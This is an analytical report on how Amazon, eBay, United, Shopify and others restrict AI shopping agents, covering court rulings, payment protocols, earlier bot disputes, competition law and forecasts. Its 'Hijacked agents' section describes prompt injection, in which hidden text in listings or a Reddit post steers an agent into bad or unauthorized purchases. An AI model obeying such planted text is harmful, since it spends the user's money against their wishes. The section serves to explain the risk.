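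Some of Amazon's objections were familiar. Meta had not told Amazon that Muse would visit the store, and the agent did not identify itself. Amazon also complained that Muse bypassed its personalized recommendations and so showed people products without considering their shopping history. According to Constantin, Amazon accused Muse of scraping account data and said the agent appeared to capture and store customers' login details.

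When Meta launched Muse, it said that the assistant "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", and that anything a user shares goes into secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it. This does not fully answer Amazon, which may still object to anyone but the customer holding a password, even if the system stores it safely and hides it from the AI model.

Even if the model never sees a password, Meta's computers could still contact Amazon. Meta can rely on much of the Perplexity ruling if Muse runs on the customer's own device and uses the customer's browser, but its position is weaker if Muse browses from Meta's servers.

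The Ninth Circuit first considered whether Perplexity's servers communicated directly with Amazon's. When an agent browses from the cloud, its developer's servers do communicate directly with the store's. The developer could still argue that its servers are a tool the customer uses remotely, as in Cablevision. But Power's users had also asked for its help, and the court distinguished Power from Perplexity partly because Power's own systems had connected to Facebook. A cloud agent that keeps shopping after a store has told its developer to stop therefore looks more like Power than like Comet.

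Miller (2026) points out in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules* that this gives developers a reason to move their agents onto customers' devices. Customers may notice little difference, since either design can find and buy the same product, but an agent in the customer's own browser is harder for the store to detect than one in a data center.

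## On what terms do platforms admit AI agents now?

The Ninth Circuit left Amazon free to restrict AI agents through its terms with customers, and several other platforms also restrict them in their terms. Few platforms ban all agents. More often they ban agents that lack permission and give permission to partners they choose. Approved agents usually need a person to confirm the purchase.

| Platform | Rule for agents without an agreement | Way in |
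|---|---|---|
| United Airlines | No booking or changing tickets | Written permission |
| eBay | No automated access at all | eBay's express permission |
| Amazon | Identify yourself, and leave if asked | Unclear, since Amazon has blocked the best-known agents |
| Shopify stores | No payment without a person's final review | Shopify's own checkout tools |

### Amazon's rules and its blocks

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) include a section on agents, meaning any software that acts with some independence for a person or company. An agent must give its name in the user-agent string of every request, in the form "Agent/AmazonAgent". It must answer truthfully if asked whether it is human, and it may not imitate human typing or solve CAPTCHAs. Amazon can refuse access to any agent, even one that is open about what it is.

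As written, these terms admit agents that identify themselves, but in practice Amazon has told most of the big AI companies to keep out. By the summer of 2025 its robots.txt file disallowed crawlers from Anthropic, Perplexity and Google, and that August it added others from Meta, Huawei and Mistral, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI’s ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025) reported that in November Amazon added the software ChatGPT uses to fetch live pages when someone asks a question.

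Amazon claims more freedom on other companies' sites than it gives AI agents on its own. Its Amzn-User software fetches live pages to answer customers' questions, and Amazon warns in its developer documentation that the software "may not follow all robots.txt directives" because a user may have started the request. Perplexity defends Comet with much the same argument.

Amazon kept the section on agents when it revised its conditions on August 14, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026). The revision sends most disputes with customers to private, individual arbitration, and no award sets a precedent for anyone else. If Amazon accuses a customer of breaking the rules on agents, a court may therefore never publicly interpret those rules.

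Since March 2026, Amazon has also required the software its sellers use, such as programs that adjust prices automatically, to identify itself. When Amazon announced the change on its seller forum, one seller asked whether "automated software" included the ordinary program that collected orders and sent back tracking numbers.

### eBay and United

eBay's user agreement already prohibited robots that lacked its permission. Since February 20, 2026, it has also named "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and any process that tries to place orders without human review, as PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* reports. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT.) The mention of human review could suggest that an agent is welcome if its user checks the order. But the old ban on all "automated means" is still there, in the new text quoted by Value Added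 Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, so checking the order does not replace eBay's permission.

eBay had already put similar wording in the robot policy on its website in December 2025, according to CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*. The ban presumably does not apply to OpenAI, which had worked with eBay on a trial of its Operator agent, as EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* notes. eBay offered Bidder's Edge much the same choice in 1999.

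On November 11, 2026, United announced that it was banning AI agents from booking flights for travelers. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) mentions Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots as examples of the agents that consumers are turning to. United's *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) warns that customers who share their passwords with an agent risk unintended purchases or lost miles. It adds that agents could break federal rules, because a passenger has to confirm at check-in that their bags contain no banned items such as explosives. That is a good reason to keep agents away from check-in, but not to stop them from booking seats.

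The airline also has a commercial reason. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, wants to avoid a new intermediary between the airline and its customers. Airlines still pay GDSs for bookings, so Kirby has reason to worry that another company could one day charge for access to passengers.

United's contract of carriage now lets it cancel any reservation made by an unauthorized agent. Amazon can also cancel orders at its discretion, but a canceled flight can hurt the customer more because rebooking may mean paying a much higher fare. United also plans to enforce the ban through travel agencies and aggregators. Its contracts with many of them give it some power over agents that never visit its own site, though the agencies would still have to detect those agents.

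United has kept its public pages open to search engines. Southern (2026) reports in *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* that United's new terms require written permission for agents and forbid "grounding", in which an AI system bases its answers on United's data. A search engine sends travelers to United to book, as Google Flights does for Southwest, while a chatbot might answer their questions without sending them to the airline.

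Other travel companies have instead chosen to offer apps inside chatbots. Booking.com and Expedia were among the first companies to do so in ChatGPT, in October 2025. These apps show the agency's hotels and flights in the conversation, so the agency decides what the chatbot receives. It is unclear how United's ban will affect the flights that agencies show there. Ticket sellers' older bans on automated buying, such as the one Ticketmaster enforced against RMG, probably cover AI agents too.

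### "Checkouts are for humans"

Shopify allows agents to shop but wants a person to make the final decision. Its July 2025 policy states that "checkouts are for humans" and bans any process that lets an agent pay without a final human review, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Adds Guardrails to Control Agentic Purchases*. It tells developers to use Shopify's own checkout kit. Shopify put the policy in its stores' robots.txt files, which agents can ignore, but it also controls the checkout and can refuse an order there.

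Some stores now publish directions for agents. The *Agent Instructions* page of the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art's shop gives the web address to use for product searches and links to the refund policy. An agent that follows these directions doesn't have to navigate pages designed for people, and the shop can tell that the visitor is an agent.

Human review is less useful when the customer is inattentive, and someone who buys groceries through an agent every week may soon approve each order without reading it. Even so, requiring review limits how fast a reseller can buy, and it means the shop has a customer who agreed to the price.

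### How a licensed purchase works

Several groups of companies have published protocols, or shared technical rules, for purchases by agents. Put together, they would work roughly like this:

1. A customer asks an agent to buy a kettle for no more than $60. The agent contacts a shop and attaches a digital signature, made with a secret key that its developer holds.
2. The shop looks up the matching public key, which the developer has published, and checks the signature. It then decides whether to deal with this agent.
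3. The agent puts a kettle in the cart, and the shop replies with the full price, including tax and delivery.
4. The customer approves the kettle and the price. If the agent is buying unattended, it shows the shop limits that the customer signed earlier, such as the $60 maximum.
5. A card network or payment processor issues a token, which replaces the card number and works only within set limits.
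6. The shop charges the token, sends the kettle and handles any return.

Many agent purchases skip some of these steps. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, for example, covers the approval and the token, and the agent otherwise uses the shop's normal checkout.

Web Bot Auth handles the signature in the first two steps. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare has promoted it because anyone can forge a user-agent string, but only the holder of the secret key can produce the signature. The signature also expires and names the site it is meant for, so a copied one is of little use. Amazon still asks agents only for a user-agent string.

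Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature and adds Visa's approval of the agent. It also shows whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay, and can carry details that help the shop recognize a returning customer.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, sets out how a customer authorizes an agent to buy on their behalf. The customer signs a "mandate", a record of either the exact cart they approved or the limits within which the agent may buy. If the customer later denies ordering an item, the shop and the bank can check the mandate.

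The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google developed with Shopify and other retailers, gives agents and shops a common format for searching, filling a cart and checking out. Shopify's stores support it by default. Their standard instructions require the customer's explicit approval at checkout and limit the number of requests from one IP address. In November 2026, people in a thread on Shopify's developer forum were still discussing how an app could get permission to complete a checkout, which suggests that Shopify lets more developers build apps that fill a cart than apps that complete a checkout.

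OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol covers both the order and the payment. According to the protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI sends the payment details to the shop's payment processor, which returns a credential that works only for the purchase the customer approved. OpenAI's developer documentation requires that a repeated request return the same result, so that a dropped connection doesn't lead to a duplicate purchase.

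| Method | What the shop can check | What it still can't know |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | The name the agent gives | Whether the name is true |
| Web Bot Auth | Whose key signed the request | Whom the agent is acting for, or whether it will behave |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | That Visa has approved the agent | Whether the agent understood its customer |
| Google's AP2 | That the customer's key signed this cart or these limits | Whether the customer read them, or the agent chose well |
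| UCP | That the order is in the expected format | Who sent it, unless the shop also checks a signature |
| OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | That the payment fits the approved purchase | Whether the customer will be happy with it |

These checks would not stop every bad purchase. If a prompt injection made the agent choose a useless $59 kettle, the signature would still be genuine, the price would be under $60 and the token would work, so the purchase would go through. The records would only help the customer, the shop and the bank work out afterwards what happened.

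A signature doesn't solve the reseller problem either. A broker could use a well-known agent to buy from many accounts, and each request would carry the same valid signature as an ordinary customer's.

### What became of Instant Checkout

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. More than a million Shopify merchants were due to follow. Merchants paid a small transaction fee, according to McKay's *OpenAI launches in-chat Shopping for ChatGPT*. Walmart also signed up, and Target announced its own app inside ChatGPT.

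Instant Checkout lasted about five months. OpenAI removed it on March 4, 2026, according to *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* by the research company Forrester. Forrester points out that the feature did not show whether a product was in stock. That is a serious gap for a shop, because a customer who pays for an unavailable product wants a refund and may blame the shop.

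OpenAI then left checkout to merchants and focused ChatGPT on helping people find products, according to *OpenAI's agentic commerce shift* (Josef, 2026). Josef writes for Checkout.com, a payment company that gains when merchants run their own checkouts, but OpenAI's later products fit the description.

OpenAI's partnership with Shopify seems to have survived in another form, although Forrester thought it appeared to be over. By the end of April, Shopify merchants could sell through ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and Google's Gemini, with Shopify's payment service, Shop Pay, handling payment, according to the consultant's blog post *Shopify Agentic Storefronts April 2026* (2026). In effect, Shopify kept the part of the sale that OpenAI had tried to take over. The post adds that merchants who switch the feature on appear in all four unless they opt out of some.

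In November 2026 OpenAI moved back toward purchases. On November 11, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) described new OpenAI tools that let companies manage profiles in ChatGPT and answer customers' questions there. Two days later OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet.

ChatGPT Wallet lets dots, OpenAI's personal agents, pay with a customer's card without seeing its number. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026), the customer reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID. American Express, Mastercard or Visa then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. OpenAI also keeps a record of what the customer allowed.

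Unlike Instant Checkout, Wallet is meant to work with the payment systems that businesses already have, but the shop still has to allow the agent to use its site. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) asks websites to check that they aren't blocking agents by accident. Fraud filters may also reject a genuine purchase. OpenAI has published advice for businesses and is working with fraud-detection companies on these problems. It can do less about companies that block agents on purpose, among which Constantin lists United, Amazon, Schwab and JPMorgan.

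OpenAI expects customers eventually to let agents buy things on their own, within limits on spending, categories or time. Doing so in a Shopify store would break Shopify's rule requiring a final human review, so either Shopify would have to relax the rule or OpenAI would have to keep asking customers to review each purchase.

### OpenAI's deal with Amazon

In October 2025 an interviewer asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether Amazon would follow Walmart into ChatGPT. "If I were them, I would fight back," Altman said. On February 27, 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced a partnership that included a $50 billion investment by Amazon in OpenAI.

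Amazon's partnership with OpenAI mainly concerns cloud computing and AI models, including custom models for Amazon's own products. Forrester speculated in March that it might lead to an Amazon "buy" button in ChatGPT, or to the two companies sharing data on what people shop for. Neither appears to have happened. According to Constantin, CNBC reported when OpenAI launched Wallet in November that Amazon, a $50 billion investor in OpenAI, still stopped OpenAI's agents from buying in its store.

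Amazon has not ruled out admitting outside agents. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in late 2025 that the company was talking to makers of shopping agents and expected to find ways to work with them. He complained that many agents got prices, delivery times and stock wrong. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* reported that Amazon was advertising that December for someone with experience in "agentic commerce" to work on deals.

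### Amazon's own agents on other sites

Amazon would rather have customers use its own assistants. Its shopping chatbot, Rufus, at first summarized reviews, and later compared products and bought them automatically when the price fell to a chosen level. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026), Amazon replaced Rufus in May 2026 with Alexa for Shopping, which answers some searches from the main search bar, so customers no longer have to look for a separate button.

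Amazon also has a feature, Shop Direct, that shows products Amazon doesn't sell and links to the shops that do. For some of these products, customers can tap a "Buy for Me" button, and Amazon's agent completes the purchase on the other retailer's site while they stay in Amazon's app.

Some of those retailers never asked to take part. *The House Rules* (2026), a post on a developers' blog, accuses Amazon of copying half a million products from independent shops without permission. That figure may well cover the whole program, including retailers who were happy to get the orders. Amazon told Perplexity that an agent should respect a business's decision whether to participate. Amazon has let shops opt out, but a small shop can't make that decision until it finds out that Amazon has listed its products.

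If an unwanted listing on Amazon shows an old price or a sold-out product, the shop has to deal with the disappointed customer. Jassy complained that outside agents would cause similar problems for Amazon. In March 2026 Amazon began accepting product feeds, through which merchants can choose to send it their product details. This should make the listings more accurate, but it doesn't by itself remove shops that never sent a feed.

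### Who pays, and who keeps the customer

AI companies have not settled on what to charge shops for bringing them sales. OpenAI charged merchants for Instant Checkout but is taking no cut of Wallet purchases for now. It may want shops to get used to agents before it charges them. Sucharita Kodali, a Forrester analyst, told CNBC that retailers who sell through ChatGPT risk having to "pay a toll on someone else's highway" for sales they could have made themselves.

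Shops still do most of the work after a sale. Under OpenAI and Stripe's protocol, the merchant and its payment processor handle refunds and chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a disputed payment. With Wallet, shops also set prices and handle delivery, returns and customer service. Customers keep their card's usual protection if a kettle arrives broken. It is less clear who pays if the agent buys the wrong kettle, since the customer approved the order.

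When a customer buys a kettle through an AI agent, the shop that ships it learns the customer's name and address but may not learn what else the customer considered. The AI company can see the whole conversation, including the kettles the customer rejected and the price they were willing to pay. Amazon uses information like this to recommend products and sell advertising. PPC Land puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $19.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 26 percent from a year earlier. A modest transaction fee from agents would not replace much of that revenue.

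### How many people shop this way?

Many people use chatbots to look for products. A working paper by OpenAI's economists, cited by Modern Retail, put shopping questions in ChatGPT at about 50 million a day in 2025. In a February 2026 Forrester survey of US adults online, ChatGPT was the third most used service for product searches in the past month, after Google (71 percent) and Amazon (54 percent).

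In November 2025 ChatGPT brought in fewer than 2 of every 100 visits to Walmart's site. It supplied about 36 percent of the visits that came through links on other sites, up from about 20 percent a few months earlier, but such links accounted for less than 5 percent of all visits.

Amazon expected its assistant Rufus to add more than $10 billion a year in sales, and said that shoppers who used it were 60 percent more likely to complete a purchase. That comparison probably overstates Rufus's effect, because someone who asks detailed questions about a kettle is already more likely to buy one.

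ChatGPT Wallet is too new to have useful figures. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying ones, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), but OpenAI has started by offering Wallet to US adults on its Pro plan. OpenAI should be able to count how many purchases its agents complete and how many the shops reject, since every approval creates a record.

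## How are platforms likely to constrain AI agents?

At the end of 2028, most large platforms will probably still turn away AI agents they haven't approved, while admitting a few from big developers on negotiated terms. The earlier fights over bots suggest this outcome. But AI agents differ from fare scrapers and ticket bots in several ways, some of which favor the agents.

### Twelve earlier fights

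The table gives the year of the main ruling or settlement.

| Year | Fight | Intermediary | Legal tool | In court | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | eBay and Bidder's Edge | Auction aggregator | Trespass | Preliminary injunction for eBay | No crawling without eBay's permission |
| 2003 | American and FareChase | Fare-scraping software | Terms of use, trespass | Temporary injunction for American | Settlement on undisclosed terms |
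| 2007 | Southwest and BoardFirst | Check-in service | Terms of use | Ruling for Southwest | No known deal |
| 2007 | Ticketmaster and RMG | Ticket-bot maker | Terms of use, copyright, hacking law | Preliminary injunction for Ticketmaster | Judgment of about $18 million |
| 2011 | US government and Wiseguy | Ticket broker with bots | Criminal charges, including hacking | Three guilty pleas | Probation |
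| 2016 | Facebook and Power Ventures | Social media aggregator | Hacking law | Ruling for Facebook | No known deal |
| 2018 | Ryanair and Expedia | Online travel agency | Hacking law | Judge let the claim proceed | Settlement, and Ryanair's flights left Expedia |
| 2021 | Southwest and Kiwi | Online travel agency | Terms of use | Preliminary injunction for Southwest | Permanent injunction by consent |
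| 2021 | FTC and three brokers | Ticket brokers with bots | BOTS Act | Settlements | Brokers paid 10 to 15 percent of the penalties |
| 2022 | LinkedIn and hiQ | Data scraper | Hacking law, terms of use | hiQ won early, LinkedIn won later | $500,000 judgment against a defunct company |
| 2022 | Nike and resellers | Sneaker bots | Terms of sale | No lawsuit | Draws, canceled orders, restocking fees |
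| 2025 | Ryanair and Booking.com | Online travel agency | Hacking law | Judge overturned Ryanair's verdict | Partnership |

Platforms won the contract claim in all five of these fights where judges ruled on one (FareChase, BoardFirst, RMG, Kiwi and hiQ), though some of the rulings were provisional. Platforms did worse with civil hacking claims, where their only clear win was Facebook's against Power Ventures.

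Booking.com is the only intermediary in the table that clearly ended up with permission to sell. It had many customers to offer, but so did Expedia, which lost Ryanair's flights.

The table is reasonable evidence of which claims judges accept, but poor evidence of how often these fights end in a deal, because a private license leaves no court record, and neither does a startup that drops a feature after the first angry letter. Suppose that of 100 disputes, the startup gives up in 50, the two sides sign a private license in 40, and ten go to court, one of which ends in a license. Then 10 percent of the disputes in court records would end in a license, compared with 41 percent of all disputes. I made up those numbers, but private deals were certainly common. Continental licensed some scrapers and stopped others, and Ryanair signed agreements with a series of travel agencies.

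The sample is also small and heavily weighted toward US airlines. Several of the rulings came before Van Buren, the 2021 Supreme Court decision that narrowed the US hacking law.

Deals can also take years. Ryanair and Booking.com announced theirs almost five years after Ryanair sued. At that pace, Amazon and Perplexity would reach a deal in late 2030.

### What advertising does to the sums

Shops are likely to be more welcoming to AI agents than ticket sellers were to bots. A ticket seller that blocks a bot still sells the ticket to someone else. Most things people ask agents to buy are not scarce, so a shop that blocks an agent may lose the sale.

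Advertising, however, gives at least Amazon a reason to restrict agents. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $68 billion in 2025, about 10 percent of its total revenue. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* forecasts $83.34 billion for 2026. An agent that goes straight to a product skips the sponsored listings that a person would have scrolled past. If the agent does load ads, a person may not see them, and Amazon argued in its case against Perplexity that it has to filter out such views before billing advertisers.

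Suppose a store makes $4 on a kettle and another $3 from ads the shopper sees while buying it. If the store admits the agent, it earns $4. If it blocks the agent, some customers come back and buy the kettle by hand, which earns the store $7, and the rest buy elsewhere, which earns it nothing. Blocking earns more as long as fewer than three in seven customers, or about 43 percent, go elsewhere.

The same calculation gives the fee per order at which the store would do equally well by blocking the agent or admitting it. All the inputs are illustrative.

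| Share of blocked customers who buy elsewhere | Store that earns $3 an order from ads | Shop with no ads |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Needs a fee of $2.30 | Would pay up to $0.40 |
| 20% | Needs a fee of $1.60 | Would pay up to $0.80 |
| 40% | Needs a fee of $0.20 | Would pay up to $1.60 |
| 60% | Would pay up to $1.20 | Would pay up to $2.40 |

A shop without ads gains from any agent that brings it an order. EMARKETER expects that smaller sellers may welcome agents if the visits turn into sales, but it warns of a race to the bottom on price, a risk the table omits. An agent that checks five shops before it buys may take the order to a cheaper rival, so every shop except the cheapest has less reason to admit it.

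A store funded by ads should block AI agents unless their operators pay a fee, as long as few customers would leave over the block. Once most customers would leave, the store should consider paying the operators instead. Airlines ended up paying global distribution systems (GDSs) for much the same reason. A store could also ask an agent to show sponsored listings to its user, as Ryanair's agreements require travel agencies to show Ryanair's own prices.

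It is hard to say how much of Amazon's resistance to agents is about protecting its advertising business. Bishop reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency when it blocked Meta's Muse. Amazon has also complained that agents bypass its personalized pages, which is at least close to a complaint about ads. But United, which has no advertising business on Amazon's scale, also banned agents. For some companies, wanting to keep direct contact with customers seems to be reason enough to ban agents.

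### Developers that can bargain

FareChase was a small software company that needed American Airlines' fares far more than the airline needed it, whereas the makers of AI agents include some of the largest companies in the world. *AI agents*, a July 2026 opinion from France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, finds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84 percent of the market for AI agents.

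Amazon has so far kept even large companies' AI agents out of its store. It blocked Meta's Muse even though the two companies are business partners, as Constantin notes. It keeps out OpenAI's agents despite having invested $50 billion in OpenAI. In 2025 it cut off Project Mariner, Google's shopping agent, and stopped buying Google Shopping ads, according to EMARKETER. Giving up those ads suggests that Amazon is not very worried about losing traffic.

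Still, a large developer can do things that FareChase could not. It can pay for years of litigation, or include access to the store in a bigger deal over cloud computing or AI models. Above all, it can wait until it has too many users for platforms to refuse. The Autorité says that AI agents send e-commerce sites less than 5 percent of their traffic today but could send 20 to 25 percent by 2030. If the share grew at a steady rate from 5 percent in mid-2026, it would reach 10 or 11 percent in mid-2028. Amazon could probably still manage without that traffic, but many smaller shops could not.

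### Hijacked agents

FareChase's software looked for fares in a fixed format. If American Airlines had hidden instructions for the software in a page, it would have ignored them or, at worst, copied them. An AI agent uses the same model to read the page and its user's request, so it is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which instructions placed in a page can change what the agent does.

A marketplace is particularly exposed to text meant to mislead agents because outside sellers and reviewers write much of what appears on it. The seller of a bad kettle could falsely claim, in text invisible to people, that every other kettle has been recalled. If many customers use the same agent, a trick that works on one customer's agent will probably work on most of the others. The marketplace would then have thousands of unhappy customers at once, some of whom would blame it.

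Hidden text in listings can manipulate AI agents, which gives platforms a security reason to refuse agents that they didn't have against fare scrapers. But a platform controls its own pages, so it can scan listings for hidden text and ban the sellers responsible, which no outside developer can do.

Amazon has a better argument about attacks that start on other sites. In Brave's demonstration of an attack on Perplexity's Comet, the malicious instructions were in a Reddit post. An agent that read such a post and then opened its user's Amazon account could place orders there, even if Amazon's own pages contained no malicious instructions. Amazon could limit the damage by making the customer confirm each order and each new delivery address, but only if it knows that an agent is using the account. Prompt injection is therefore a stronger reason to require agents to identify themselves than to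 block them altogether.

A platform that runs its own agent will also find it harder to argue that agents are unsafe. Amazon's Buy for Me reads other shops' pages, which could also contain hidden instructions. If Amazon argues that agents are too dangerous for its store, it will have to explain why its own agent is safer on other shops' sites.

The Ninth Circuit thought Amazon had offered little evidence of danger. One large, well-documented theft through a hijacked agent would provide that evidence, and would probably help platforms more than any legal argument they have made so far.

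### Platforms with agents of their own

Many of the platforms that refuse outside agents offer a competing one. Amazon has Alexa for Shopping, and Meta has Meta AI inside WhatsApp. In a white paper, ICLE, a law and economics research center, describes new AI companies as trying to get their assistants onto as many platforms as possible, and established platforms as building in their own to keep users from leaving.

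The nearest precedent is the airline-owned reservation systems, which favored their owners' flights until regulators intervened. Few of the companies in the table of past fights competed with the intermediary in this way, though LinkedIn arguably did.

A platform that favors its own agent gives competition authorities a reason to step in, and in Europe they already have.

### What competition law could force open

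Companies connect their own systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API. In October 2025 Meta announced a ban on rival general-purpose AI assistants using the API, and from January 15, 2026, Meta AI was the only one left on WhatsApp. In March Meta let the others back in for a fee. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) treats the fee as equivalent in practice to the ban. On June 9 the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms while it investigates.

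The Commission's competition chief has indicated that it would do this again. Ribera (2026) says in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that Meta had let AI assistants talk to WhatsApp users just as it let other businesses, "like online travel agents", do so. The order can last until June 2029.

Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and "some of the largest companies in the world" would now get a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). That is true, but the order also covers much smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke. In its full decision, the Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified shutting them out, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

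Interim orders are also quick. The Commission acted about eight months after Meta announced its policy. Italy's competition authority, which was already investigating Meta, took about two months, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. By comparison, Italy fined Ryanair 32 months after the airline began the conduct at issue.

The same approach would be harder to use on a shop. Ribera stressed that Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing, with no new engineering. Amazon has never had a general arrangement for outside agents to buy in its store, so a regulator would have to design one, with rules on identification, payment and returns. The regulator would also have to show that Amazon is dominant in some market where agents need access.

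The EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets special rules for the largest platforms, does not clearly help agents get access to online shops. One article requires fair access for business users, but Hogan Lovells describes it as covering app stores, search engines and social networks. Another covers operating system features. In January 2026 the Commission began spelling out what Google must do under that article, and its proposals would give rival AI assistants on Android phones the same integration with Google's apps that Gemini has.

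EU law may therefore give AI agents access to phones before it gives them access to online stores. Stores could still be affected, because an agent with deep access to a phone could presumably use a store's app much as the phone's owner does. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from a network of free-market think tanks, objects that the Commission is forcing open phones and data for systems that are "inherently unpredictable". The risk of prompt injection partly supports that objection.

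Hogan Lovells also expects platforms to argue that they paid to build their customer base and that forced access would discourage others from investing. The UK's competition authority, in a report the firm quotes, worries more about lock-in. If agents can't move between platforms, consumers may get stuck with whichever agent their platform supplies.

US antitrust law generally lets a company choose whom it deals with, so one shop's refusal to deal with agents is hard to challenge. FBT Gibbons' *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins* calls it a harder question whether large platforms could break the law by coordinating their blocks or by systematically steering customers to their own agents. No evidence of coordination has emerged. Amazon, Shopify, eBay and United all restricted agents within about 16 months, but each had its own reasons.

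Meta has been on both sides of this argument. It blocked rival assistants from WhatsApp, and the Commission ordered it to let them back in. Three months after that order, Meta sent Muse into Amazon's store without asking Amazon for permission.

### Eight forecasts to the end of 2028

The probabilities are this report's own judgement, based on the earlier fights and adjusted for the differences above. They do not come from a statistical model.

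| By December 31, 2028 | Probability | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A US court orders an AI company to keep its agent off a platform, or to pay damages, under contract or tort law | 55% | Amazon's new claims fail or settle, and no other platform wins |
| Amazon, eBay or a large US airline suspends customers' accounts for using an AI agent | 75% | Only warnings, blocked sessions and canceled orders come to light |
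| Amazon lets another company's agent buy in its store under an agreement | 65% | Amazon still admits only its own agents |
| An AI company publicly agrees to pay a large platform for access by its shopping agent | 40% | Every known deal is free, or the platform pays |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic hold most of the agent agreements that Amazon, eBay and large US airlines sign | 75% | Smaller developers hold at least half (no result if there are fewer than three agreements) |
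| A large US seller of tickets, shoes or consoles requires a government ID or face scan to buy in a public release | 65% | Phone numbers, cards and account history remain the strictest checks |
| Congress does not extend the BOTS Act to ordinary retail goods | 90% | The Stopping Grinch Bots Act or a similar bill becomes law |
| A European competition authority opens a formal case over a shop's or travel company's exclusion of AI agents | 55% | No authority opens one |

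**Contract claims.** Southwest's wins over BoardFirst and Kiwi are the main precedents. Constantin points out that Amazon has also turned to contract law, both in its block on Muse and in its new complaint against Perplexity. The probability is only 55 percent because an agent's developer, unlike Kiwi, may never have accepted the platform's terms, and because two years is short for a contested case.

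Platforms will still bring hacking claims. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Amazon met the $5,000 loss requirement in the trial court, which Ryanair failed to do in its own case. Amazon lost on appeal because Perplexity's Comet runs on the customer's computer. TechSpot reports that Meta's Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so Amazon would have a better hacking claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity.

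Platforms may suspend the accounts of customers who use agents. Ryanair deleted accounts in bulk when it was fighting travel agencies, and Nike's terms let it suspend resellers. But customers who shop through agents are worth keeping, so platforms will probably start with warnings, as Amazon did with its pop-up. If they do move on to suspensions, a few would be enough to worry other customers who use agents.

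Platforms could also sue their customers, a possibility Goldman raises in comments published with McCarthy's post. He worries that if websites add more contractual restrictions on access, people could get into serious legal trouble just for not checking whether each site allowed their visit. Lawsuits against ordinary shoppers will probably stay rare, because suspending an account is cheaper than suing and looks less vindictive.

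Southwest began selling through Expedia about four years after it sued Kiwi. Amazon could make a similar change. It has said it expects to work with outside agents eventually, and OpenAI is an obvious first partner because Amazon owns a stake in it. Amazon's advertising revenue is the main reason to doubt that it will work with an outside agent by 2028. An early agreement would probably require the agent to identify itself and the customer to confirm each purchase.

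**Past cases don't clearly show who will pay for access.** Airlines pay GDSs, while Ryanair gives approved agencies access without paying them. The sums above suggest that an ad-funded store would want the AI company to pay. But outsiders may not learn who pays, because companies often keep such terms secret and could include the payment in a larger cloud computing contract. In Europe, the WhatsApp decision makes it risky for a dominant platform to charge a high fee.

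**Large and small developers.** Ryanair formed a partnership with Booking.com, while Farelogix lost the GDS data it needed and closed part of its business. The five companies named in the forecast already have users that platforms would want to reach. Small developers will do better where a platform publishes standard terms for everyone, as Shopify does. But the Autorité de la concurrence warns that even there, newcomers have to follow technical standards they did not help write.

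**Identity checks.** Nintendo required Switch 2 buyers to have a long playing history, and Nike asks for a verified phone number. AI can now solve most of the puzzles that shops might use instead. A passport check makes it much harder for one reseller to pose as 600 people, though it does not prove that a person is at the keyboard, since a customer's agent could submit the passport. The FTC's lawsuit also puts pressure on Ticketmaster, which rejected an identity check in 2021 as "too effective". Shops that sell everyday goods, such as kettles, have no reason to ask for a passport.

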